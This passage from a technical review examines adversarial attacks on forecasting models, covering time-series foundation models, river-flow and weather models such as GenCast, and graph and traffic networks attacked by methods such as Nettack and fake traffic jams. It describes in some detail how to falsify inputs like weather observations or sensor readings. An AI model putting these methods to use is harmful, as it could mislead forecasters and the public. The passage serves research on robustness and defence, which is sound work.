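Tripling the budget doubled the error under the non-selective attack but raised it by only 17% under the selective one. Extrapolating linearly from the three values gives an error without perturbation of about 0.24 for the selected steps and 0.06 for the others. This estimate is crude, since an attack can also reach its limit at peaks, but it suggests that most of the 2.17-fold difference comes from which steps are counted. Running the model on the same steps without an attack would show whether it does.

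Choosing when to attack could still be valuable, because an error at peak demand may cost an operator more than the same error at night. But *INTARG* doesn't meet the requirement that each reading have only one value. If it perturbs one window and leaves the next one clean, the readings they share return to their original values. It also doesn't specify what its loss compares the forecast with, and nobody knows the next value at the time of the attack. A fully realistic attack would have to act in real time, leave each altered reading as it is, and plan for the later windows that will include it.

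### Pretrained forecasters

Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Zhang and colleagues attacked six of them. TimesFM, TimeMoE and Chronos borrow heavily from language models and produce their forecasts piece by piece. Chronos most resembles a language model because it sorts values into bins, treats the bins as words, and predicts a probability for each. UniTS, Moirai and TabPFN-TS predict all future steps at once. TabPFN-TS adapts a model made for tables.

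The eight datasets cover traffic, cloud computing, electricity, electrical transformers, sales, weather, solar power and births. The models read 128 past values. Each attack could alter the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them, by up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the input. These perturbations are not small, although Zhang and colleagues write of "minimal" ones. For a series with unit variance, the largest limit is one standard deviation, ten times the usual limit for classifiers. For other series, the limit's size relative to the standard deviation depends on the units, because variance is in squared units.

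They used PGD with 300 steps and, as the main black-box attack, SimBA, which tries a small change in one direction at a time and keeps it if it helps. PGD does not work on Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which sort their inputs into bins and so provide no usable gradient. Averaged over all budgets and datasets, the absolute error rose by these amounts:

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 3,300% | 224% |
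| Moirai | 92% | 40% |
| UniTS | 47% | 7% |
| TimeMoE | 31% | 77% |
| TabPFN-TS | not possible | 135% |
| Chronos | not possible | 43% |

TimesFM was by far the most fragile. On the solar data, its error under PGD was about 50 times its clean error. A low clean error can't explain this, because UniTS had almost the same clean error as TimesFM on several datasets. On daily births, for instance, both had a clean error of about 2%, but PGD multiplied TimesFM's error by 31 and raised UniTS's by only 6%.

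Zhang and colleagues associate two design features with robustness. The first is sparsity. TimeMoE sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks, and they suggest that this switching disrupts the gradient. SimBA, which doesn't use the gradient, did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets, so TimeMoE's 31% probably reflects gradient masking and is weak evidence of true robustness. The second feature is training on several tasks at once, which they credit for the resistance of UniTS to both attacks. This explanation is more plausible, but they didn't test it by training a version of UniTS on forecasting alone. Chronos also looks fairly robust, but only against the weaker kind of attack.

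Targeted attacks could move some models' forecasts far toward the attacker's target. PGD closed 58% of the gap between TimesFM's forecast and its mirror image, and nearly 80% of the gap to a forecast with an added drift. Shifting only part of the forecast was harder, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the models rely on smooth patterns. These results support only weak conclusions, though, because UniTS's attacked forecasts ended up several times further from the partial-shift targets than its clean ones. An attacker can always get the clean forecast by leaving the input unchanged, so results like these reflect a failed search and aren't evidence that the model is robust.

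The position of the altered values also mattered. In most models, the inputs closest to the forecast had the largest gradients. PGD tended to degrade the forecasts of larger models more, but SimBA did not.

Zhang and colleagues found that longer inputs made the models more accurate without an attack but more fragile under one. When they lengthened the input from 128 to 512 values and let PGD alter the last half, the error grew more than sevenfold. Su and colleagues found the opposite for SegRNN, whose error under attack fell as they lengthened the input from 48 to 120 values. Differences between the tests may explain the conflicting results. In the first test, the attacker gained 192 more values to alter and could change each by up to half a standard deviation. In the second, the whole input grew by only 72 values and the attacker could change each by only 10%, so the extra information may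 have helped the model more than the extra values helped the attacker.

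## Attacks on river and weather forecasts

River and weather forecasts let researchers make two comparisons that most forecasting experiments don't allow. Both fields have long used models built on physical principles, so researchers can attack a learned model and a conventional one in the same way and compare how much their forecasts worsen. Forecasters also know roughly how large their measurement errors are, so researchers can set the size of the attacker's changes to the input relative to those errors.

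### River flow in 1,347 German catchments

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) compares two models that estimate daily river flow from daily weather in a catchment, the area that drains to one point on a river. One is an LSTM with 254 hidden units, trained on all the catchments together. The other is HBV, a widely used conceptual model that tracks water through five stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater, and has 14 parameters to calibrate for each catchment. Both models take precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply never ran out. The version of HBV used is differentiable, so FGSM works on both models.

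The main budget was 0.2, meaning 0.2 mm of water per day or 0.2 °C. The precipitation data differ from rain gauges by 1 to 2 mm per day on average and the temperatures are off by about 0.6 °C, so a single change is well within the measurement error. But a sustained change doesn't average out over time as most random error does. An extra 0.2 mm every day adds up to 73 mm a year. In a typical catchment, two precipitation products differed by 1.38 mm on an average day, but the average signed difference was only 0.09 mm.

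The researchers measured accuracy by the mean squared error and by the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE):

$$\mathrm{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, $a$ the ratio of their standard deviations and $b$ the ratio of their means. A perfect forecast scores 1. For the test years 2011 to 2020, the results were:

| | LSTM | HBV |
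|---|---|---|
| Median KGE, clean | 0.833 | 0.681 |
| Median KGE, attacked | 0.728 | 0.517 |
| Median drop in KGE per catchment | 0.082 | 0.156 |
| Same, where clean KGE was 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Same, where clean KGE was 0 to 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Median rise in squared error | 0.075 | 0.133 |

The LSTM was more robust at every level of clean accuracy, and its median score under attack was better than HBV's median score without an attack. Catastrophic failure was rare, as the number of catchments with a KGE below −1 stayed at one for the LSTM and rose from one to three for HBV. Both models did worst in dry catchments, where the squared error rose most.

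The researchers also varied the budget from 0 to 0.5. In most catchments accuracy fell roughly linearly, with KGE dropping by about 0.05 for the LSTM and 0.08 for HBV for each extra 0.1 of budget. In one catchment they examined closely, the predicted flow was nearly linear in the budget on almost 90% of days. The predicted flow was also mostly linear along 100 random directions.

### What a single gradient step can establish

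The FGSM results give only a lower bound on how fragile both models are. The researchers argue that an iterated attack could hardly do better, because the models' response is nearly linear. They ran one such attack, BIM, on several catchments and found little difference, but they don't publish the figures.

If a model is linear near the clean input, further gradient steps will indeed choose nearly the same signs. But FGSM may miss the worst case even then, because the loss is quadratic. Let $e_t$ be the clean error on day $t$ and $k_t$ the change in predicted flow per unit of budget. Averaging over $n$ days,

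$$\mathrm{MSE}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t e_t^2 + \frac{2\varepsilon}{n}\sum_t e_t k_t + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}\sum_t k_t^2$$

FGSM sets the signs to maximise the middle term and ignores the last one. The aim is to add water where the forecast is too high and remove it where the forecast is too low. Soil and groundwater carry water over from one period to the next, so the additions and removals partly cancel. At larger budgets, adding water every day or removing it every day could increase the error more. An attacker targeting one flood could choose every sign to change the flow on that day, instead of raising the average error over many days.

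FGSM also misses the effects of HBV's thresholds, because a hard switch has a derivative of zero. For example, HBV treats precipitation as snow below a set temperature and as rain above it, so warming a day from just below the threshold to just above it sends water towards the river at once. A search without gradients might therefore find HBV more fragile than it looks, which would strengthen the LSTM's lead. There is no equally obvious effect that FGSM would miss in the LSTM, but a ranking from a one-step attack can still reverse under a stronger one, as it did for some time-series classifiers.

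It is also unclear how robust a river model should be, because real rivers rise when more rain falls, and a model that ignored its inputs would be perfectly robust but useless. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* acknowledges this, and notes that LSTMs have a maximum flow they can predict, often below the highest flow in their training data. Near that maximum, an LSTM would look robust because it was failing to respond to a flood. The study is good evidence that a learned river model need not be more brittle than a conventional one, but it doesn't establish that either is safe against an attacker.

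### Three attacks on learned weather models

A learned weather model typically takes the state of the atmosphere on a grid as input, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Three papers from 2025 attacked such models or closely related ones, all with full access to the weights. This access is realistic because the developers of most leading models have published the weights.

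*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks GenCast, Google's probabilistic model. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) tries to change the forecast at a chosen place without changing it elsewhere. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAAPO, which restricts the attack to chosen variables and regions.

| Attack | Model | What the attacker changes | Lead time |
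|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial observations | GenCast | All variables worldwide, in two states 12 hours apart | 2 days |
| FABLE, North America | CLCRN, a recurrent graph network | One variable, over 12 days of input | 5 to 6 days |
| FABLE, global | FourCastNet, adapted | One variable, over 3 days of input | 30 to 36 hours |
| WAAPO | FourCastNet | All 20 variables in the starting state, or temperature only, or one region only | 24 hours |

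### Gradients through repeated forecast steps

A weather model that takes its own forecasts as input works like a recurrent network whose hidden state is the weather, so an attacker can define a loss at the target time and use backpropagation through time. WAAPO backpropagates through four passes of FourCastNet, each of which advances the forecast six hours. On the global data, FABLE backpropagates through only one pass because its adapted FourCastNet predicts all 12 steps at once.

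GenCast is harder to attack. It produces each 12-hour step by starting from random noise and removing the noise in 40 stages, guided by the two previous weather states. A two-day forecast takes four such steps, or 160 stages, which is too many to backpropagate through. Imgrund and colleagues replace the 40 stages with two:

1. Draw one noise level from the upper half of the model's range and one from the lower half.
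2. Start from random noise at the higher level and let the model reduce it to the lower level.
3. Let the model remove the remaining noise, and use the result as the next weather state.

Four forecast steps then need only eight stages. The attack repeats the calculation 50 times with fresh random draws, so the perturbation doesn't depend on one sample of noise. After each update, it shifts and rescales the perturbation so that, for every variable, the mean is zero and the standard deviation stays within the budget. The attack uses the shortcut only to compute gradients, and the researchers measure success on forecasts from GenCast itself. With the simpler single-level shortcut, the attack kept 72% of its effect on temperature, 59% on wind and 34% on precipitation.

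### How large the changes were, and what they did

For GenCast, the natural yardstick for a perturbation is the background error, the typical gap between a short-range forecast and the state that forecasters later settle on. Imgrund and colleagues let the attack raise this noise by at most 0.25%. Because independent noises add in variance, a perturbation with a standard deviation of $s$ times the background error multiplies the total noise by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, so the limit allows $s = 0.07$. The attack can alter every value on the global grid, so the paper's statement that it alters less than 0.1% of the measurements seems to refer to the increase in noise.

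The attack targeted forecasts for 100 populous places at random times in 2022. A noise increase of about 0.08% was enough on average to produce a false forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the largest perturbation allowed, the attack added 30.7 metres per second to the wind, 24.6 °C to the temperature and 221 mm to 12 hours of rain. It could also hide real events. With changes made two and a half days ahead, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan from the forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. It also removed the European heat wave of 2006, but the altered forecast showed summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would question.

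Even a test given the exact variance of the normal errors would detect the wind and temperature attacks only about 3% of the time, and the rain attack 0.2% of the time. These rates are for the smallest perturbations that produced an extreme forecast. Perturbations at the full budget, which had the most dramatic effects, raise the error variance by 0.5%. With more than five million values on the grid, that is about eight times the sampling error, so the same test would almost certainly detect them. In practice, nobody knows the normal error variance that precisely.

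FABLE's limit was much looser, at 2.5 standard deviations, or about 53 °C for the global temperature data. The average change was only about 0.2 °C, but Deng, Galib and colleagues don't compare either figure with observation error. The attack uses a wavelet transform to split the input into coarse and fine patterns, replacing neighbouring values $a$ and $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. It penalises changes to the fine patterns less than changes to the coarse ones. The usual goal for temperature was to move the forecast at one place by 9 to 10 °C.

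On the North American temperature data, FABLE came about as close to the target as the best earlier attack and changed the rest of the map about half as much. On the global temperature data, its error at the target was nearly five times that of the best earlier attack. For precipitation, it came no closer to the target than random noise did. FABLE is therefore stealthy partly because it is a weaker attack.

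WAAPO's perturbations are larger than they seem. Arif and colleagues compare them with random noise of 0.3 standard deviations on all 20 variables, and report that the temperature-only perturbation has 57% of that noise's total size. Because this perturbation is all in one variable, its typical size there is $0.565 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{20} = 0.76$ standard deviations. That is about 16 °C if one standard deviation is 21 °C, as in FABLE's global data, and no thermometer network is that inaccurate. The regional attack has 10.5% of the noise's total size, which comes to about 0.6 standard deviations within its patch if it also alters only temperature.

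The attacks were meant to make FourCastNet's 24-hour forecast resemble the state of the atmosphere at 120 hours. The temperature-only attack brought the forecast closer to that target than to the true weather. The regional attack changed the forecast over South America but did not reproduce the target there, perhaps because the model mixes information between regions. Both results come from a single starting state, and Arif and colleagues present them as maps without error figures. The results show that FourCastNet responds to large, unphysical changes in its input, but they are weak evidence about attacks that could pass as measurement error.

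### Follow-up tests

In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) reran the GenCast attack to find out which small changes to the real atmosphere might prevent extreme rain. They set a perturbation limit of 0.07 in normalised units, which matches the calculation above if the unit is the background error. The attack could change only temperature and wind, in one of the two input states, 12 hours ahead. It still cut the predicted rain by 95% over 219 extreme events.

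In cases from India and Mozambique, the rain suspiciously vanished from the forecast without falling anywhere nearby. The perturbations were also largest high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. When Ueyama and colleagues gave the same perturbations to GraphCast, another learned model, the rain decreased in the Indian and Brazilian cases but not enough in a Japanese one. This suggests that the attack partly exploits quirks of GenCast. Those quirks are a bigger problem for someone hoping to control the weather than for an attacker, since a false forecast needs no physical basis. The GraphCast results also suggest that a second model could expose some attacks.

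None of these papers put the same perturbation through a conventional weather model, as the HBV comparison did for river forecasts. The real atmosphere also amplifies small disturbances, so some of GenCast's sensitivity may be correct. Ueyama and colleagues point out that comparing the two kinds of model fairly is difficult. Conventional models need starting states in which variables such as wind and pressure are in balance, and a perturbation that breaks this balance may die out quickly.

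Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, attacked longer forecasts, using GraphCast predictions of cyclone tracks over 72 and 228 hours. The attacker can alter only two input states but has to steer up to 38 later steps. To make this easier, they first edited the finished forecast until a storm-tracking program found the desired path, then searched for an input that produced a similar forecast, and finally refined that input. When they edited the forecast directly, the tracking program found 56% of the target tracks at 72 hours and 75% at 228 hours. Those figures measure how easily one can fool the tracking program, not how robust GraphCast is. The team allowed input changes of up to three standard deviations, far more than Imgrund and colleagues did.

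### Data assimilation and access to observations

Attackers can't normally write values onto a weather model's grid. They can tamper with observations, which forecasters combine with a recent short-range forecast in a process called data assimilation. For a single quantity with one observation $y$ and a short-range forecast $x_b$, the combined estimate is

$$x_a = x_b + w\,(y - x_b), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

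where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Falsifying the observation by $d$ moves the estimate by only $wd$. With more sources, each one gets a smaller weight.

That weight determines whether this stops the GenCast attack. To produce a false forecast of extreme wind, the attacker has to change values on the grid by about $0.04\,\sigma_b$. If the compromised source has a weight of 0.2, the attacker has to falsify its readings by $0.2\,\sigma_b$, which is easy to hide. If the weight is 0.01, the attacker has to falsify them by $4\,\sigma_b$, and routine quality checks might reject them. Imgrund and colleagues say that one can't determine the influence of a single satellite precisely. They based their budget on an average over roughly 100 satellites and consider it conservative.

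Assimilation also spreads each correction to neighbouring places and related variables, so an attacker may be unable to produce the exact pattern of changes computed from the gradient. FABLE's fine-grained changes and WAAPO's temperature-only changes would probably be disrupted most. None of the three attacks faced this obstacle, because they all started from data that had already been assimilated. The obstacle may shrink, since some newer systems learn to forecast directly from raw observations, which could let an attacker compute gradients for the observations themselves.

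Weather services also issue new forecasts several times a day, so the next forecast could correct one based on a false state. The attacker would have to keep tampering until someone acted on the false forecast. But each short-range forecast carries earlier errors into the next assimilation, so Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker might spread smaller changes over a longer period, though they did not test this.

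An attacker might plausibly gain access to weather observations. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that forecasters assimilate, and many countries operate them. Deng, Santos and colleagues cite a 2014 intrusion into the US weather agency NOAA that disrupted satellite data. They also mention a French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, where unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather. Changing one thermometer, however, is much simpler than coordinating tiny changes across the globe, and it doesn't require a forecasting model.

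## Attacks on graph models and traffic forecasts

An attacker can change a graph model's output at one node by altering the features or links of another, because changes spread between neighbours.

### How a change spreads from node to node

Most graph models work in rounds of message passing. In each round, every node combines its own values with those of the nodes it has links to. The most common target of attacks is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, write one round of it as

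$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W), \qquad \hat{A}_{uv} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{uv}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}$$

Each row of $H$ holds one node's values. An entry of $\tilde{A}$ is 1 if its two nodes are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The number of links of node $u$, including the one to itself, is $d_u$. $W$ holds the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

A smaller example replaces all this with a plain average. Four speed sensors stand in a row, with links between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Each sensor's output is the average of its own reading and its neighbours' readings:

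| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Output after one round | 40 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 30 |
| Output if sensor 3 reads 50 | 40 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 45 |
| Output with a link between 1 and 4 | 40 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 40 |

Raising sensor 3's reading changes the outputs of sensors 2 and 4 but not of sensor 1, which is two links away. A second round of averaging carries the change to sensor 1, raising its output from 36.7 to 41.7. Adding the link raises sensor 4's output from 30 to 40 even though every reading is unchanged.

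Averaging also dilutes changes. A new neighbour gets a third of the weight at a node that had one link, but only 1% at a node that had 98.

### Why links are harder to attack by gradient

An attacker can change a traffic reading by a small amount, so the derivative with respect to that reading describes the effect of a possible change, but the attacker can only add or remove a link in the graph. One can still treat the link as a weight between 0 and 1 and compute a derivative, but it describes the effect of a fractional change that the graph doesn't allow.

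The four sensors show how this can go wrong. Let $w$ be the weight of the link between sensors 1 and 4. After two rounds of weighted averaging, sensor 1's output is 36.7 at $w = 0$, 36.5 at $w = 0.5$ and 37.8 at $w = 1$. The derivative at $w = 0$ is −3.3, so an attacker using the gradient to lower the output would add the link, which would raise the output by 1.1. The derivative doesn't capture the link's second effect, which is to carry sensor 1's own high reading into sensor 4's average in the first round and back to sensor 1 in the second.

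Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient with the true change in loss on a real graph and found that the two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign. Testing every combination of changes is also infeasible, because a graph with 2,810 nodes has almost four million possible links and the number of combinations multiplies with each further change.

### Nettack

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, does not use gradients for links. The main test case was a citation network, in which the nodes are papers, the features record the words each paper contains, and the links are citations. The model predicts each paper's topic, and the attacker tries to make it misclassify one particular paper.

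1. Train a substitute model, a GCN with two rounds and no nonlinear function between them. Its class scores are simply $\hat{A}^2 X W$, where $X$ holds the features.
2. For every allowed change to one link or one word, compute how much it raises the best wrong class's score relative to the correct one.
3. Make the most damaging change, and repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Give the altered graph to the real model.

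Dropping the nonlinear function makes the second step computationally feasible. When one link changes, a short formula updates each entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time, and only the part of the graph near the target matters. The scores are linear in the word features $X$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing a word.

The fourth step differs between evasion attacks, where the model finishes training before the graph changes, and poisoning attacks, where it trains on the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues mostly report poisoning because models of this kind usually train on the same graph they classify.

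They also tried to make the changes hard to notice. Real networks have many nodes with few links and a few nodes with very many, and a statistical test checks that the altered graph keeps this distribution. The threshold is so strict that two samples from the same distribution would fail the test 95% of the time. The attack may add a word to a paper only if the word already occurs elsewhere together with enough of the paper's other words. Without this rule, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

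The table gives the share of target nodes that a GCN still classified correctly after retraining. PolBlogs is a network of links between political blogs.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| FGSM, adapted to links | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random links to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, altering only five neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

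On the two citation networks, the gradient baseline did nearly as well as Nettack, so misleading derivatives did little to weaken the attack there. On PolBlogs, though, it did slightly worse than choosing links at random. The budget was also generous, allowing two more changes than the target has links. A paper with three citations could thus receive five changes.

Changing links moved the substitute's scores further than changing words did, probably because a new link brings in all of another paper's words at once, while a word change adds or removes just one of 2,879 words. Using both worked best and needed only about three changes to flip the answer.

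### Gradients through training

Nettack goes after one node at a time. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, wanted to lower a model's accuracy on the whole graph by poisoning it. The difficulty is that the weights depend on the graph:

$$\max_{A'} \; \mathcal{L}_{atk}(f_{\theta^*}(A')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}(f_\theta(A'))$$

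Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter and differentiates through 100 training steps of a substitute model, much as backpropagation through time differentiates through the steps of a recurrent network. It then flips the link whose gradient indicates the most damage, retrains the substitute model from scratch, and repeats. Because it computes a new gradient after every flip, an error in one gradient doesn't carry over to the next choice. The attacker doesn't know the test nodes' labels, so it uses the substitute model's predictions instead.

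By changing 5% of the links, Metattack raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. On Citeseer the error rate rose from 28.5% to 34.6%, which made the GCN worse than a simple classifier that ignores the links. A version of the attack that ignored the graph's effect on training raised the error rate on Cora-ML to only 17.2%. About 81% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML added links, mostly between papers on different topics.

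Zügner and Günnemann changed links amounting to 25% of the graph, then tested combinations of clean and poisoned weights and graphs. A model with weights trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. A model with weights trained on the poisoned graph was only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. Nearly all of the harm therefore came through the weights, and an attacker who could make these particular changes only after training would do almost no damage.

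### Fractional links

A third approach allows fractional links during the search and removes them at the end. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a version of PGD that gives every possible change a value between 0 and 1. After each gradient step, a projection brings the total back within the budget. The attacker then uses the values as probabilities to sample many ordinary graphs. The attacker keeps the sample that does the most damage, as *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) describes.

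In the four-sensor example, a link of weight 0.5 lowers sensor 1's output more than either no link or a full link, so the search may settle on a value that no real graph can reproduce. The method also has to track every pair of nodes, which becomes impractical on large graphs.

### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

By 2022 dozens of papers had proposed graph models that supposedly resisted such attacks. Almost all of them had tested their defence with changes computed on an ordinary, undefended GCN. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. They then designed an adaptive attack for each one, which takes the defence into account.

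The Jaccard-GCN defence deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. The attacker only has to choose links that pass the filter, and a working attack took half an hour to build. An attack on another defence, SVD-GCN, took three days. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a version that keeps only its main patterns, and the derivatives through this step are very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues approximated the step with weights that estimate how much of each new link would survive. With 2% of the links changed, accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24%.

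On average, the adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40%, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy, so poor settings don't explain the result. Two of the seven defences kept some advantage in some tests. A brute-force search that tried every possible flip on the real model was usually the most effective attack on single nodes, and Nettack rarely beat it.

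Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran about 453,000 experiments with seven attacks under uniform conditions. Nettack was still the strongest attack on homophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to share a class, but the second weakest on heterophilic graphs, where they don't. A crude baseline that picks links by the nodes' degrees and features, without using gradients or a substitute model, did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models on homophilic graphs.

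They also found that the usual choice of targets makes attacks look too strong. With one to five changes, the attacks fooled undefended models on only 5 to 28% of the nodes with the most links. In 2018, 95% of nodes with at least 100 links were misclassified after Nettack attacks, but Nettack was allowed more changes on nodes with more links. The two results are consistent if the number of changes needed is roughly proportional to a node's number of links, as Mujkanovic and colleagues found.

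GNNGuard, which filters links by the similarity of the nodes they join, was the best defence in the 2026 benchmark on graphs where linked nodes share a class. Attacks that changed one link succeeded against it on about 5% of targets. Ngo and colleagues left fully adaptive attacks out of the benchmark, arguing that real attackers seldom know the defence, but Mujkanovic and colleagues had already used such attacks to weaken GNNGuard and six other defences. The 5% is therefore a reasonable guide to attackers who don't know the defence, but not to the worst case. On one graph, the attacks never succeeded because GNNGuard deleted every link, leaving a model that ignored the graph.

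Large graphs are also harder to attack. On a citation graph with 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit.

### One sensor in a traffic network

Traffic forecasting models pass messages between sensors and model how speeds change over time. The links between sensors usually represent roads, which an attacker can't add or delete, so attacks change the sensor readings instead. These readings are continuous, so ordinary gradient methods work on them. An attacker can't control every sensor and has to choose which ones to tamper with.

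*Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, 2021) limits the attacker to a single sensor. To avoid using future speeds, the attack steers the forecast towards the highest speed in the data if traffic is slow now, and towards the lowest if it is fast. It computes one fixed perturbation for all sensors, then applies it to one sensor at a time and counts how many forecasts end up wrong by more than 5 km/h. A genetic search finds the sensor with the highest count, and the attack then computes a new perturbation for that sensor from the current readings.

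The data came from 200 detectors in California, and the models forecast speeds 15 minutes ahead. DCRNN is the recurrent one of the three. The numbers are increases in the average percentage error over the whole network, relative to its clean value:

| Attack | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sensor, up to 15 km/h | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Same sensor, random noise | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
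| Sensor with the most links | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| All sensors, up to 2 km/h | 15.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% |

Random noise on the same sensor did far less harm, so most of the damage comes from the design of the perturbation. The choice of sensor also matters, and the best-connected sensor was a poor target, perhaps because its many neighbours also steady one another's forecasts. The recurrent model was about as fragile as the others.

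The average increase of 15% is modest, and would turn an error of 4% into one of 4.6%. But the error grew by more than 30% for 17 to 22 of the 200 sensors. The attacker needs the model itself to find the weak sensor and compute the perturbation.

### Choosing sensors without future labels

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) lets the attacker alter 10% of the sensors and choose a new set as traffic changes. The future speeds are unknown, so the attack uses the model's own forecast plus a little random noise instead. The noise keeps the gradient from being zero at the start. The attack runs a few steps of PGD on all sensors, keeps the 10% with the largest gradients, and runs PGD again on those alone.

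They tested the attack on Graph WaveNet with two standard datasets, PEMS-BAY (325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area) and METR-LA (207 in Los Angeles County). On PEMS-BAY the mean absolute error rose from 1.98 to 6.13 miles per hour, and on METR-LA the strongest version of the attack raised it from 6.35 to 7.94. The paper's headline figure of 67.8% is the increase on PEMS-BAY divided by the error after the attack. Measured against the clean error, as is usual, the increase is 211% on PEMS-BAY and 25% on METR-LA.

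Careful selection of sensors contributed little to this. An ablation on PEMS-BAY separates the two parts of the method:

| Sensors | Perturbation | Error (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Computed for those sensors | 6.13 |
| Random | Computed for those sensors | 5.90 |
| Selected | Ordinary PGD | 4.60 |

Picking sensors at random reduced the attack's effect by only 0.23 mph, while using ordinary PGD reduced it by 1.53 mph. The choice of sensor made a threefold difference in the single-sensor results, but it matters less with 32 sensors because a random set will usually include some influential ones.

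The perturbations were also very large, as each altered reading could move by half of the full speed range. If that range is about 80 mph, a 40 mph shift in the forecasts for the attacked sensors alone could raise the network average by as much as 4 mph, nearly the whole increase. However, errors did spread in a separate test with randomly chosen sensors, where morning-peak accuracy fell by 60% at the attacked sensors and by up to 47% at their neighbours.

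Liu, Liu and Jiang also prove an upper limit on how far such an attack can move a model's internal values. After $L$ layers, the squared change is at most

$$(\lambda \beta C)^{2L}\, \varepsilon^2 \eta$$

where $\lambda$ bounds the weights, $\beta$ depends on the activation function, $C$ is the largest number of links at any sensor, and $\eta$ is the number of altered sensors. Each layer multiplies the bound by the same factor, just as each time step does in the worst-case bound for a recurrent network. With $\lambda\beta = 1$, $C = 10$ and two layers, the factor is already 10,000, so the formula is far too loose to guarantee anything useful.

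### Fake traffic jams

Zhang (2026) argues in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* that earlier tests were wrong to measure average error across a whole city. An attacker who wants to send drivers away from a particular road does not care about that average. If an attack adds 20 mph to the error at five of 325 sensors, the network average rises by only 0.3 mph.

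Zhang also drops the usual limit on the size of the perturbation. Someone who controls a sensor can make it report any speed, and what gives the attack away is a reading that makes no sense. The attack therefore imitates a real traffic jam. With $z = x + \delta$ for the altered readings, it solves

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i \in S} \ell(\hat{y}_i, y^{jam}) + \lambda_1 \|\delta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_i |z_i - \bar{z}_i| + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,t} |z_{i,t} - 2z_{i,t-1} + z_{i,t-2}|$$

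The first term pulls the forecasts on the target route $S$ towards a low speed. The second keeps the number of altered readings small, the third keeps each reading $z_i$ close to the average $\bar{z}_i$ of its neighbours, and the last penalises abrupt changes over time. An attacker without access to the model can compute the perturbation using a substitute model.

In tests on five models and three datasets, the error on the target route grew several-fold while the network-wide error barely changed. Training the models on ordinary norm-bounded attacks gave little protection. Zhang's defence adds a detector that flags readings that conflict with those upstream and downstream, and passes these flags to the forecaster as an extra input. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, it did better than training on the fake jams in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

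By default, the attacker controls the sensors on the target route and their immediate neighbours. A forecaster that receives consistent reports of a jam on a road should predict a jam there, because otherwise it would also miss real jams. Much of the damage in this setting is therefore a sensor failure that would mislead any accurate model. The case where the target's own sensors still report correctly is harder and more informative.

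### Temporal graph networks that keep a memory

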